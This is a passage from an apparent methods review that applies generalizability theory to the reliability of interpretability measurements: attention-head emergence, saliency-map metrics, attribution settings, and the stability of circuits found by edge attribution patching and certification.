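- development: it appears at a similar point in training;
- position: it sits at a similar depth;
- relation: it works with other components in the same way;
- configuration: it occupies a similar region of the space of weights.

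Trott studied when and where attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or word fragment form, using nine training seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia model. These heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, whatever the seed. For each model, Trott tracked how the strongest such head developed over training. The resulting curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they look, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, but the curves themselves clearly show the shared timing. The layer in which the heads formed varied much more. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether they affect the model's predictions, so the study doesn't establish their function.

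The researcher can therefore score the strongest head of a given type, or the step at which it appears, without matching heads between models. This also shows that a finding can extend to new seeds in one respect but not in another.

Generalising beyond the models studied is harder. Trott observes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, since companies and laboratories train them for their own purposes. Few come with several training seeds. A researcher who studies one model has only one level of the model facet, so they cannot estimate how much models vary and should limit their claim to that model.

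### Random or fixed

A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand in for others of the same kind, and fixed if the claim covers only the conditions in the study. Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that test questions are never a random sample, because experts select them and nobody could list all the questions they might have chosen. Shavelson and Webb answer with a weaker requirement, exchangeability, which lets a facet count as random if the researcher would be just as willing to use other conditions instead.

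Prompts that a script generates from a list of names and objects pass this test easily, but attribution methods may not. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a head, and a knockout measures the effect of removing it, so a researcher may have good reason not to accept one in place of the other. In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), Brennan notes that making the method a facet blurs the line between reliability and validity. If different methods agree, that is some evidence that they measure the same thing.

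Fixing a facet raises the coefficient, because variance from the interaction between the object and that facet then counts as signal. In the running example in Brennan's module, students write three essays and two raters mark each one. The coefficient is 0.74 if the essay prompts are random and 0.88 if they are fixed. The second figure is legitimate, but it doesn't show how the students would do on other prompts. At least one facet has to stay random, because if all of them are fixed, every repetition is identical and the error is zero by definition. This is why rerunning a plain gradient on a fixed input gave an uninformative correlation of 1.

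Averages over a fixed facet can also mislead. Shavelson and Webb discuss a study that averaged observations of teachers in reading and mathematics lessons, although teachers behave quite differently in the two subjects. They recommend reporting the results for each condition as well as the average. The same advice applies to prompt templates that activate different circuits, because an average over two templates may describe a circuit that the model uses for neither. Huebner, Skar and Huang provide a tutorial on designs with a fixed facet in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*.

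### Crossed or nested

In a crossed design, every head gets a score under every combination of seed, prompt and method. In a nested design, some conditions occur only within others, which merges their effects. For example, if each prompt has its own seeds, researchers can't tell whether a seed raises scores in general or only on that prompt.

Brennan prefers a crossed design for the first study, which is meant to estimate the sources of variance. A researcher can use a crossed study to predict how a nested one would perform, but a nested study does not contain enough information to predict how a crossed one would. Some nesting is unavoidable because each feature belongs to one dictionary and each head to one model.

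A hundred sentences generated from one template still sample only one template. If the claim is about the task in general, the study should treat templates as a separate facet, with sentences nested inside them.

### The variance model

Write o for the object, s for the seed, p for the prompt and m for the method. In a fully crossed study, each score is the overall mean plus 15 effects:

X = μ + o + s + p + m + os + op + om + sp + sm + pm + osp + osm + opm + spm + (ospm, e)

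The effect o is the difference between a head's universe score and the average across heads. The effect p raises or lowers the scores of all heads on a given prompt. The effect op is specific to one head on one prompt. The last term combines the four-way interaction with any error the design does not identify. The effects are uncorrelated, so the variance of a single score is the sum of their 15 variances.

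Only effects that involve the object can change the order of the heads. If one method gives every head 0.2 more than another method does, the ranking is the same. There are therefore two kinds of error variance. For scores averaged over n_s seeds, n_p prompts and n_m methods, and with each group of letters now standing for a variance:

relative error = os/n_s + op/n_p + om/n_m + osp/(n_s n_p) + osm/(n_s n_m) + opm/(n_p n_m) + (ospm, e)/(n_s n_p n_m)

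absolute error = relative error + s/n_s + p/n_p + m/n_m + sp/(n_s n_p) + sm/(n_s n_m) + pm/(n_p n_m) + spm/(n_s n_p n_m)

Each kind of error has its own coefficient:

generalizability coefficient = o / (o + relative error)

index of dependability = o / (o + absolute error)

The generalizability coefficient is the right one for rankings and correlations, and it replaces reliability in the attenuation formula. The index of dependability suits decisions that depend on the level of a score, such as keeping every edge above a cutoff of 0.1.

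Attribution methods often give scores in different units. If one method's scores are ten times as large as another's, the analysis will show a large interaction between heads and methods even if both methods rank the heads in the same order. Standardising the scores within each method before the analysis, or replacing them with ranks, solves this. It also removes the differences in level between methods, so the index of dependability no longer reflects them.

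### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher scores the heads of one model and finds these variances: 0.40 between heads, 0.05 for head × seed, 0.20 for head × prompt, 0.25 for head × method, and 0.10 for the residual. The other interactions are zero. The generalizability (G) study estimates these variances. The decision (D) study uses them to choose a design for later measurements and needs no new data.

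The variances add up to 1.00, so a score from one run has a generalizability coefficient of 0.40 / 1.00 = 0.40. Averaging over ten prompts divides the head × prompt variance and the residual by ten, but leaves the rest as it was:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.01) = 0.55

The table gives the result for several designs.

| Seeds | Prompts | Methods | Runs | Relative error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
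| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 (fixed) | 10 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

Seeds are the easiest thing to vary, but varying them improves reliability the least here. Increasing the number of prompts from ten to thirty barely helps either, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of method. Spreading the same thirty runs over three methods raises the reliability coefficient from 0.56 to 0.72. By the attenuation formula, this raises the maximum correlation between the scores and any criterion from 0.75 to 0.85.

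Applied to a reliability of 0.40 and ten prompts, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.87 instead of the correct 0.55, because it divides all of the error by ten, including the part unrelated to prompts. Brennan makes the same point with the essay example, where doubling the number of prompts gives 0.85 by Spearman-Brown and 0.82 by the correct calculation. The gap is much larger here because the method contributes so much of the error.

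In the last row, the researcher has fixed the method, so the head × method variance counts as signal instead of error, and the coefficient becomes 0.65 / 0.73 = 0.89. The scores are the same as in the row with ten prompts and a coefficient of 0.55, but the researcher is now making a claim only about how much the heads matter by this method, rather than by any acceptable method.

Suppose the variances of the main effects of seed, prompt and method add up to 0.20. The generalizability coefficient for one run is still 0.40, but the index of dependability is 0.40 / 1.20 = 0.33. A researcher who keeps all heads above a fixed cutoff will keep more heads on some prompts than on others, even when the heads are in the same order.

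Nesting can help at this stage. If the researcher uses a new seed for each of the thirty runs, instead of the same seed throughout, the head × seed variance is also divided by thirty. This raises the coefficient from 0.72 to 0.79 without any extra runs.

### Hidden facets

If the same researcher had changed only the seed and kept the prompt and method the same, the two sets of scores would have correlated at 0.85. Everything the reruns share counts as signal in that correlation, including the head × prompt and head × method variance. Brennan calls a condition that never varies "hidden and fixed", and shows how such conditions inflated reliability estimates for tests in which students carry out practical tasks. In a Californian science assessment, the variance between students was 0.298, but the student × task variance was 0.493. On these figures, two raters' marks for the same task would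 have correlated at about 0.84, while the reliability coefficient for one task marked by one rater was only 0.32.

The remedy is to vary the hidden condition, which in that case meant using more tasks. Making the tasks more alike would also raise reliability, but Brennan warns that it would lower validity, as happened with the box-tracking prompts about only the first object.

### Two designs from automated grading

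Interpretability researchers have only begun to publish analyses of this kind, but language models that grade writing raise many of the same issues. Kishore and Gui, who studied such models, both follow Brennan's 2001 textbook.

Kishore's tutorial uses simulated data, so it shows how to do the analysis but not how real models behave. In the simulation, three language models graded 120 emails in which learners of English ask a professor for an extension. Each model graded each email five times under each of four wordings of the instructions, giving 7,200 scores. When a model graded the same emails again with the same instructions, agreement was about 0.93. Once Kishore counted prompts and models as sources of error, the coefficient for a single score was 0.74. Five runs of one configuration raised it to 0.78. With four runs, the coefficient was higher when they covered two prompts and two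 models (0.88) than when they covered four prompts and one model (0.84).

Kishore had also built in a bias towards long emails. The scores, averaged over four prompts and three models, still had a coefficient of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the average score from three human graders. The bias appeared only when Kishore regressed the difference between the model and human scores on length. All three models shared the bias, so it counted as variance between emails and not as error.

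Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found shared errors in real data when they asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of mathematics lessons. The models agreed with each other more than with expert human raters. Hardy and Kim then decomposed the squared difference between each score and a measure of how much the teacher's students had learned, rather than the scores themselves. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance in that error. Combining several models worsened agreement with student learning. Averaging over attribution methods could fail in the same way if the methods share an approximation, so three variants of one gradient method are a poor sample of methods.

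Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, used real exam essays. Each of 300 candidates had written two, and 24 automated systems marked them all. The systems combined six text encoders with four statistical models that turn an encoder's output into a mark. The design was therefore 300 × 2 × 6 × 4, with 14,400 marks. The largest components were:

| Source | Share of variance |
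|---|---|
| Residual, including the four-way interaction | 34.1% |
| Candidate | 31.1% |
| Candidate × task | 9.6% |
| Candidate × statistical model | 7.7% |
| Candidate × task × encoder | 6.3% |

The encoder, the statistical model and their interaction together contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, so no system was much stricter than another, and the generalizability coefficient (0.773) and the index of dependability (0.763) were almost equal. When Gui analysed each task separately, the coefficient was about 0.87, which again shows that it rises when task is a hidden facet.

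Several of Gui's decisions are worth copying. Gui set the grid of systems before the analysis and kept in a system that gave nearly every essay the same mark, then showed that dropping the weakest encoder and statistical model raised the coefficient only to about 0.80. Gui also calculated the dependability of smaller sets of the existing systems directly, to check the D study's projections. Finally, Gui justifies holding the training seed constant on the grounds that a grading system in use is one frozen product, so the randomness of its training is not part of the error in its marks. By the same reasoning, a researcher can fix the seed of a published SAE when the claim is about that SAE, but not when the claim is about what SAEs trained by the same recipe would find.

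### Estimating the components

For a simple study of heads and prompts, the researcher calculates two quantities from the table of scores. One is the mean square for heads, which is the variance of the heads' average scores multiplied by the number of prompts. The other is the residual mean square, which measures how much the scores vary after subtracting the average of each head and each prompt. The variance between heads is then:

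o = (mean square for heads − residual mean square) / n_p

Designs with more facets require adding and subtracting more mean squares, which statistical packages can do. *GeneralizIT* (Smith, Kline and Kline, 2024) presents a Python package that requires complete and balanced data. Kishore fits a mixed-effects model in R, an approach that also works when scores are missing. Deleting 3% of the simulated scores at random changed no variance component by more than 0.001.

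The subtraction can give a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. This may be due to chance in a small sample, or a sign that the model is wrong. The 1972 book suggests replacing the negative value with zero, as Gui did. Shavelson and Webb point out that this biases the estimates, and they favour Bayesian methods, which rule out negative variances. With either approach, the original value is worth reporting, since a large negative one is a warning that the model may be wrong.

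Imprecise variance estimates are a bigger problem, which Shavelson and Webb call the theory's "Achilles heel". They cite simulations in which the variance between people was poorly estimated unless the study had at least 800 observations, and stable estimates for the facets required at least eight levels of each. Most interpretability studies can easily include eight prompts but would struggle to find eight exchangeable methods.

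Having only a few models or methods makes some variance estimates much less precise than others. In Kishore's data, the variance between models' average scores was estimated from only three models, at 0.077 with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The email × model variance was estimated from the same three models but also from 120 emails, so its interval was much narrower, from 0.126 to 0.191. With many heads and few methods, then, the generalizability coefficient may be fairly precise even if the index of dependability is too imprecise to be of much use. That precision depends on the methods being a fair sample, and a fourth method of a very different kind could still overturn the result.

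Estimates of both coefficients are imprecise when there are few objects. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, meaning software that wraps a model in extra steps. The generalizability coefficient for a single composite safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval was this wide despite 60,112 scored evaluations, because more questions can't make up for a shortage of models and benchmarks. Gringras concludes that the composite score should not be used to decide whether to deploy a model. A comparison of five attribution methods on four tasks could easily have an equally wide interval, however many prompts it used.

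The residual is often ambiguous as well. With only one score for each combination of conditions, random noise can't be separated from the highest-order interaction, as in the 34.1% residual that Gui reports. The difference matters because repeating each run would average out the noise but not the interaction. If the method is deterministic, repeating a run gives the same score, so the whole residual must be interaction. For other methods, running some of the combinations twice is enough to separate the two.

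An analysis can also merge effects that the data could have kept apart. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit of the brands that language models recommend, describes a design that treats prompts, repetitions and models as separate sources of variance. It gives a formula, which uses their interactions, for deciding whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. But the variance components it reports come from a simpler analysis that treats each combination of model and prompt as one unit. That analysis can show how much repetition matters, but not how much extra models would help, so it can't settle which the audit needs.

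Scores with a limited range cause a different problem. Probe accuracy cannot exceed 1, and many explanation scores run from 0 to 1. Objects near the limit have little room to differ, so their variance shrinks. A prompt that makes the task harder will spread their scores out again, and this change in spread appears in the analysis as an interaction between objects and prompts. Kishore recommends reporting the distribution of scores and, for short scales with many scores at the ends, checking the results against a model for ordered categories.

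### Circuits and directions

For a circuit, the variance model can use the edge scores from before the cutoff, as the attenuation formula does. If only the finished circuits or probe directions are available, the researcher can compare runs in pairs, using the Jaccard index for circuits and cosine similarity for directions, and average separately over pairs that differ only in seed, only in prompts and only in method. If the average Jaccard index is 0.9 for circuits from different seeds and 0.5 for circuits from different prompts, the prompts are the larger source of instability.

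The circuits being compared should be the same size, because chance overlap depends heavily on size. Two random circuits that each contain half of a model's edges have a Jaccard index of about 0.33, while two that each contain 1% have an index of about 0.005. The pairs of runs are not independent. Ten runs make 45 pairs, but one unusual run affects nine of them, so confidence intervals should come from resampling the runs rather than the pairs.

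## Testing the stability of attributions and circuits

Few researchers have run a fully crossed study of an interpretability method. Most vary only one or two conditions, so their conclusions depend heavily on which conditions they chose. Work on attributions started earlier than work on circuits, and some of it borrowed directly from psychometrics.

### Images as raters

A saliency map is an attribution that scores each pixel of an image for its relevance to a network's classification. Saliency methods often produce different maps for the same image, and researchers use evaluation metrics to rank the methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) asked whether those metrics were reliable. They compared the network to a person taking a battery of tests, where each saliency method is a test, each image is a rater who administers the whole battery,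 and the metric provides the test scores.

Tomsett and colleagues examined three metrics. "Most relevant first" replaces pixels from most to least relevant and records how far the network's confidence falls. A good saliency map should produce a large fall. "Least relevant first" reverses the order, so a good map should produce a small fall. The third metric replaces single pixels and correlates the change in confidence with each pixel's relevance. The researchers tested the metrics on four saliency methods, using one trained network and 10,000 small photographs. They also included an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a picture without using the network.

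| Kind of reliability | What should agree | Statistic | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Images, on how the methods rank | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Inter-method | Methods, on which images score high | Average Spearman correlation between methods | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Internal consistency | Metrics, on which maps from one method score well | Spearman correlation between metrics | −0.22 to 0.77 |

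Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. Excluding the edge detector, which ranked in a similar place on most images, lowered alpha to 0.37. Filling the replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour lowered it further, to 0.13.

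Tomsett and colleagues left out test-retest reliability because their network and saliency methods were deterministic.

The inter-rater and inter-method figures can differ widely because they have different objects of measurement. For the metric with an alpha of 0.37, the average correlation between methods was 0.67. Alpha treats the methods as the objects and the images as a facet, and the correlation does the reverse. For some images, the model's confidence probably drops quickly whichever pixels are removed first, which makes the methods' scores rise and fall together but doesn't help anyone choose between methods. The same effect may explain an odd result for SHAP, one of the four methods. Its scores on "most relevant first" and "least relevant first" correlated at 0.77. Agreement about quality should have produced a negative correlation, because a low score is good on "least relevant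 first".

A metric with a low alpha can still be useful for comparing methods over a whole dataset. If we treat 0.13 as the reliability of a single image's ranking, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.94 for an average over 100 images. The low value matters more to someone who has one image and wants to know which of its maps to trust.

Averaging over images can't resolve disagreements between metrics. Over all 10,000 images, "least relevant first" roughly reversed the ranking from "most relevant first" and put the edge detector among the best methods. Changing the fill colour from the average colour to random colours also changed the top method on "most relevant first" from the gradient multiplied by the pixel values to SHAP. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as a demonstration that such metrics can be unreliable, not as an estimate of how often they are.

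### A metric with an alpha of 0.98

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) applied the inter-rater and inter-method checks to a different set of metrics. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from a target class such as cats and two from other classes. If the network can tell the classes apart, positive relevance for "cat" should fall on the cats and negative relevance on the other photographs. Counting relevance in the right and wrong places gives the usual classification metrics, such as precision (the share of positive relevance that falls on the target photographs).

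The results were better than in 2019. On 10,000 of these mosaics, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 for ResNet50, depending on the metric, and from 0.52 to 0.67 for VGG11, an older network. Fresz and colleagues concluded that the metrics were reliable in most cases.

A high alpha can mislead, as their hardest test shows. In mosaics of two similar breeds of Swiss mountain dog, with ResNet50, precision had an alpha of only 0.24, but sensitivity reached 0.98. Sensitivity is the share of the relevance on the target photographs that is positive rather than negative, so a method that hardly ever gives negative relevance will score close to 1, even if it spreads positive relevance over the whole mosaic. B-cos, one of the four methods compared, behaves like this, and Fresz and colleagues found that such imbalances were most pronounced when the classes were hard to tell apart. The high alpha therefore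 probably reflects how consistent each method's balance of positive and negative relevance was across images, which is not what the metric should measure.

LIME, which hides random regions of an image and fits a linear model to the effects, had the best average precision on ResNet50 but the fifth best on VGG11. A ranking of saliency methods from a study of one network may therefore not hold for another. B-cos works only on networks built for it, so the effects of the method and the network can't be separated.

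### What dataset averages hide

LIME isn't deterministic, since the random seed decides which regions it hides. Other methods have settings that users choose by habit or trial and error. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) studied how much these choices matter, using 1,735 images and four classifiers, two ordinary and two trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image. They changed one setting at a time and recorded the effect on each map and on three scores for its accuracy. One score compared the map with the outline of the labelled object. The other two measured how the classifier's confidence changed as they removed the most relevant pixels from the image or added them to a blank one.

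LIME's maps changed when only the random seed changed. Across the settings in the main comparison, the object-location score for a single image had an average standard deviation of 51% of its mean for ordinary classifiers and 31% for adversarially trained ones. Similar maps could also get rather different scores. One method slides a grey patch across the image and records how the classifier's confidence changes. Making the patch one pixel larger or smaller left the maps almost identical, but the location scores had a standard deviation of about 10% of their mean.

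Bansal and colleagues calculated the spread of the accuracy scores in two ways. For single images, they took the standard deviation of each image's scores across settings and averaged these over images. For the dataset, they averaged the scores over images first and then took the standard deviation across settings. The sensitivity obvious in single images largely disappeared from the dataset averages.

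Generalizability theory explains why. A new seed raises the score on some images and lowers it on others, which is a seed × image interaction. Averaging over 1,735 images divides the variance of that interaction by 1,735, and its standard deviation by about 42. A setting that shifts the scores of all images in the same direction has a main effect, which averaging does not reduce. The number of regions into which LIME divides an image seems to have such an effect. Changing it moved the dataset average of one accuracy score about 130 times as much as changing the seed did. The seed therefore hardly affects comparisons of methods by their average scores, but it may still substantially change the map of one patient's scan.

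Some settings change what a method measures, so their effects aren't really error. When Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 19 pixels wide on a black background, the area marked as relevant grew with the size of the sliding patch. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced blank maps, because hiding a small part of the ball barely changed the classification. Patch size is therefore better treated as a fixed facet.

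More smoothing does not always improve an attribution map either, because it may remove information that distinguishes one model from another. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. As the number of copies grew, the map for an ordinary ResNet became more like the plain gradient map for the adversarially trained version, with a similarity up to 1.4 times as high.

### Reseeding the explainer and retraining the model

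An attribution can change because the explanation method is noisy or because the researcher has retrained the model. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), compared these two sources of change. The models used students' clicks to predict whether they would pass an online course. The explainer searched for the smallest change in a student's behaviour that would alter the prediction, and used it to score the importance of each feature in each week.

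For each of four courses, Swamy trained five networks that differed only in their random seed and ran an explainer on their predictions for 100 students. Swamy then ran the explainer five times, with different seeds, on the most accurate network. Importance scores varied far more between retrained networks than between runs of the explainer. For two of the courses, reseeding the explainer made almost no difference. In a course on signal processing, where the networks had an average balanced accuracy of 98%, the explainer assigned the time spent on videos in week 10 an importance of 0.00 for one network and 0.34 for another.

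The five different explanations could all be correct, because the networks may have learned to use different features. As with a published SAE, the training seed is a source of error only if the claim extends to retrained models. A teacher who uses one frozen network can ignore the seed, but a researcher who wants to know which behaviour predicts success in the course would need to average over several networks.

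Swamy reseeded the explainer only on the most accurate network, and the explainer may be less stable on the other four. Running five explainer seeds on each of the five networks would settle this and take 25 runs per course.

Adversarial training made the explanations more consistent. In the signal-processing course, the ordinary networks treated 18% of the features as important and the adversarially trained ones 5%, with similar accuracy. Bansal and colleagues also found steadier accuracy scores for adversarially trained classifiers. However, adversarial training changes the model being explained, so it doesn't help someone who needs to explain an existing model.

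### How an edge gets its score

Circuit discovery usually begins with a score for each edge, meaning a connection between two components. The exact version of this score comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to work out how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate step. For the sentence about Mary and John, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John".
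2. Run it on an altered sentence, for example with different names, and store the value that each edge carries.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give one edge its stored value from the altered sentence.
4. Subtract the original preference from the new one. The difference is the edge's score for this pair of sentences.

The result is exact for this pair, but the procedure is slow. According to Méloux and colleagues, it requires two runs of the model for each edge on each prompt. GPT-2 small, an early language model that circuit researchers often study, has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs.

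Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the third step with an estimate. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every edge, meaning how fast the output changes as the edge's value changes. Then:

estimated effect = gradient × (altered value − original value)

EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt to score all the edges. It is accurate if the output changes linearly with the edge's value, but can otherwise be badly off. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with the edge's value until that value reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the edge carries 2 on the original sentence and 0 on the altered one, the true effect is −1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Here the average gradient is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 × (−2)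 = −1, which is correct.

The researcher averages each edge's score over prompts, applies the cutoff to the absolute value of the average, and then removes any edges that no longer connect to the rest.

### How much circuits change

Méloux and colleagues looked for instability at each of these stages. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, although the scores were generally smaller and varied less in absolute terms.

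These ratios don't measure the reliability of the scores. With 100 prompts, a ratio of 0.5 gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, which is small enough to separate a strong edge from a weak one, but not two edges close to the cutoff. The ratio also includes the main effect of prompts, which doesn't change the order of the edges. To estimate reliability, a researcher would need to compare the variance from the edge × prompt interaction alone with the variance between edges.

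The next test was to find circuits with EAP-IG on different sets of prompts and measure how much the circuits overlapped. The tasks were the Mary-and-John task, subject-verb agreement, and completing a year so that it is later than a given one. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Not every combination of model and task went through all three tests, so the last column gives averages for the five that did.

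| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the prompts | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that circuits are more robust to new wording than to sampling noise, but the comparison is doubtful. A bootstrap sample draws prompts from the original set with replacement to imitate a fresh sample, so it should change the circuit about as much as a new dataset of the same size, not far more. The circuits also differed in quality. For the base version of Llama on the Mary-and-John task, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but on only 15% with new datasets. The two tests probably differed in something else, perhaps the size or source of the prompt sets.

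Changing the method's settings had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on the instruction-tuned version of Llama and compared each circuit with the median circuit. On the Mary-and-John task, one configuration produced a nine-edge circuit that shared only one edge with the six-edge median circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.07. On the year task, the lowest index was 0.09, between a circuit of 10 edges and a median circuit of 28. That index is low partly because the circuits differ in size, since the index for circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't exceed 0.36 even if the larger one contains every edge of the smaller.

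The meaning of this instability also depends on how faithful the circuits were. On the Mary-and-John task, all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable a faithful circuit would be. On the year task, six of the seven had error rates of 19% or 20% even though the circuits differed, which raises the question of whether several circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well.

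Circuits can also share a stable core of edges that a Jaccard index doesn't show. Méloux and colleagues obtained 330 circuits for GPT-2 small on the year task by varying many settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. The most common edge was in 91.5% of the circuits. A list of these frequencies is more useful than one circuit with an overlap figure, because it shows which edges to rely on.

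Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes, with an index of 1.00. A fixed threshold should be used with care because overlap depends on circuit size, and a "circuit" that contained the whole model would always pass.

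### Different causes, different remedies

Wu and colleagues argue that three kinds of variance in circuit discovery have separate causes, and that only some of it is noise.

**Resampling variance** is the change in a circuit when the researcher draws new prompts from the same distribution. Wu and colleagues trace part of it to the way EAP-IG averages gradients. It gives every step between the two inputs the same weight, even if the edge's value changes much more in some steps than in others. Suppose the value goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 5. The actual effect is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 3 and gets 3.

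Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the edge's value during that step, which gives 1.4 here. They prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, this rule ranks the branches by how much each changes the output, while the EAP-IG rule may not. They also drew four batches of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the circuits from different batches, one template at a time. In four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the circuits from CEAP overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG or more, and were about as faithful. CEAP seems to improve on EAP-IG without taking longer to run, although four batches are too few to measure the gain precisely.

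**Rephrasing variance** appears when the researcher words the task differently. To study it, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that depended on the template. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The overlap within groups shows that the method can find similar circuits for different prompts, so noise in the method is not a good explanation for the gap between the groups.

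Using more prompts won't remove this variance, so the practical response is to find a circuit for each template and restrict the claim to the templates studied. In one case, when Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, the model shifted towards singular verbs instead.

They also tested whether models trained to have few non-zero weights would reuse one circuit across templates. Overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but on one task, overlap with circuits for a different task rose by a similar amount. The sparse models may have been using the same few components for everything.

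Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but this may not conflict with these results because they compared circuits averaged over whole sets of prompts. If each reworded set contained a similar mix of templates, the averages could agree even though the templates used different circuits. Méloux and colleagues also left subject-verb agreement out of the paraphrasing test because its prompts were so simple.

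**Sample-wise variance** concerns the evaluation score. A circuit can be faithful on average and still get terrible scores on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as:

unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's response / model's response)|

The response is how much the output changes between the original and the altered sentence. If the model's response is 1.0 and the circuit's is 0.8, unfaithfulness is 0.2. If the model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, unfaithfulness is 10, even though the gap between the two responses is half as large. This seems to happen in practice, as the worst scores came mostly from prompts on which the model barely responded, and the gap on those prompts tended to be small. For one such prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one.

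The pattern also arises because, when the model responds more strongly, most of the extra response comes from edges that were already important, so a circuit of a given size captures a larger share of the total. Wu and colleagues conclude that this variance is largely harmless. Researchers can report the raw gap next to the ratio and avoid using the ratio to compare prompts.

### What a stability certificate covers

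*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee of stability instead of a measured overlap. Its procedure works with any method that takes a dataset and returns a circuit. It creates 1,000 random subsets of the dataset by deleting each example with a fixed probability, then finds a circuit on each subset. It certifies components that appear in nearly all of these circuits as in, and those that appear in almost none as out. It abstains on the rest and leaves them out of the final circuit.

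The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If p is the probability of deletion and τ is the share of circuits in which a component must appear, the number of edits is:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

For images, Anani and colleagues normally set p to 0.6 and τ to 0.95, which gives 1.17 and therefore covers one edit. Replacing one example affects only the 40% of subsets that contain it, so a component that appeared in more than 95% of the circuits before the edit must still appear in more than 55% afterwards.

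Anani and colleagues state the theorem as a guarantee that the decision about a certified component stays the same, which is slightly stronger than the formula supports. A component that drops from 95% to 55% is still in the majority of circuits, but it no longer meets the 95% threshold, so a new run of the procedure would abstain on it. The formula does rule out a switch from certified in to certified out. It gives no guarantee for components on which the procedure abstained. One of them could pass the threshold after an edit and join the circuit, so the circuit as a whole can change.

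One edit is also a small change compared with the bootstrap test, in which each sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. The guarantee can be stronger for large datasets, where Anani and colleagues reached up to 59 edits, but it never covers a different way of replacing activations, another discovery method or a retrained model. It also doesn't address rephrasing variance, because deleting prompts at random leaves the mix of templates roughly unchanged, so a certified circuit may still be an average of two circuits.

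The procedure has practical benefits beyond the guarantee. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit matched the ordinary method's accuracy with 13% of the edges instead of 30%. When Anani and colleagues searched for circuits again on unusual images of the same classes, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than the uncertified ones did. Their accuracy figures for images are harder to interpret. On one difficult set, the certified circuits were 94% accurate and the full model only 7%. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that favoured that class regardless of the image would score well. A circuit that is so much more accurate than the full model is also not closely reproducing the model's behaviour.

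### The missing combinations

The table lists what each study varied and one interaction that it could not estimate.

| Study | Varied | Kept constant | Interaction not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | Images, saliency methods, metrics, fill colour | The trained network | Method × network |
| Fresz and colleagues | Mosaics, saliency methods, metrics, two network designs | Training seed, method settings | Mosaic × method seed |
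| Bansal and colleagues | Images, classifiers, one setting at a time | Trained weights, all other settings | Seed × other settings |
| Swamy | Training seed, explainer seed, courses | Network design | Training seed × explainer seed |
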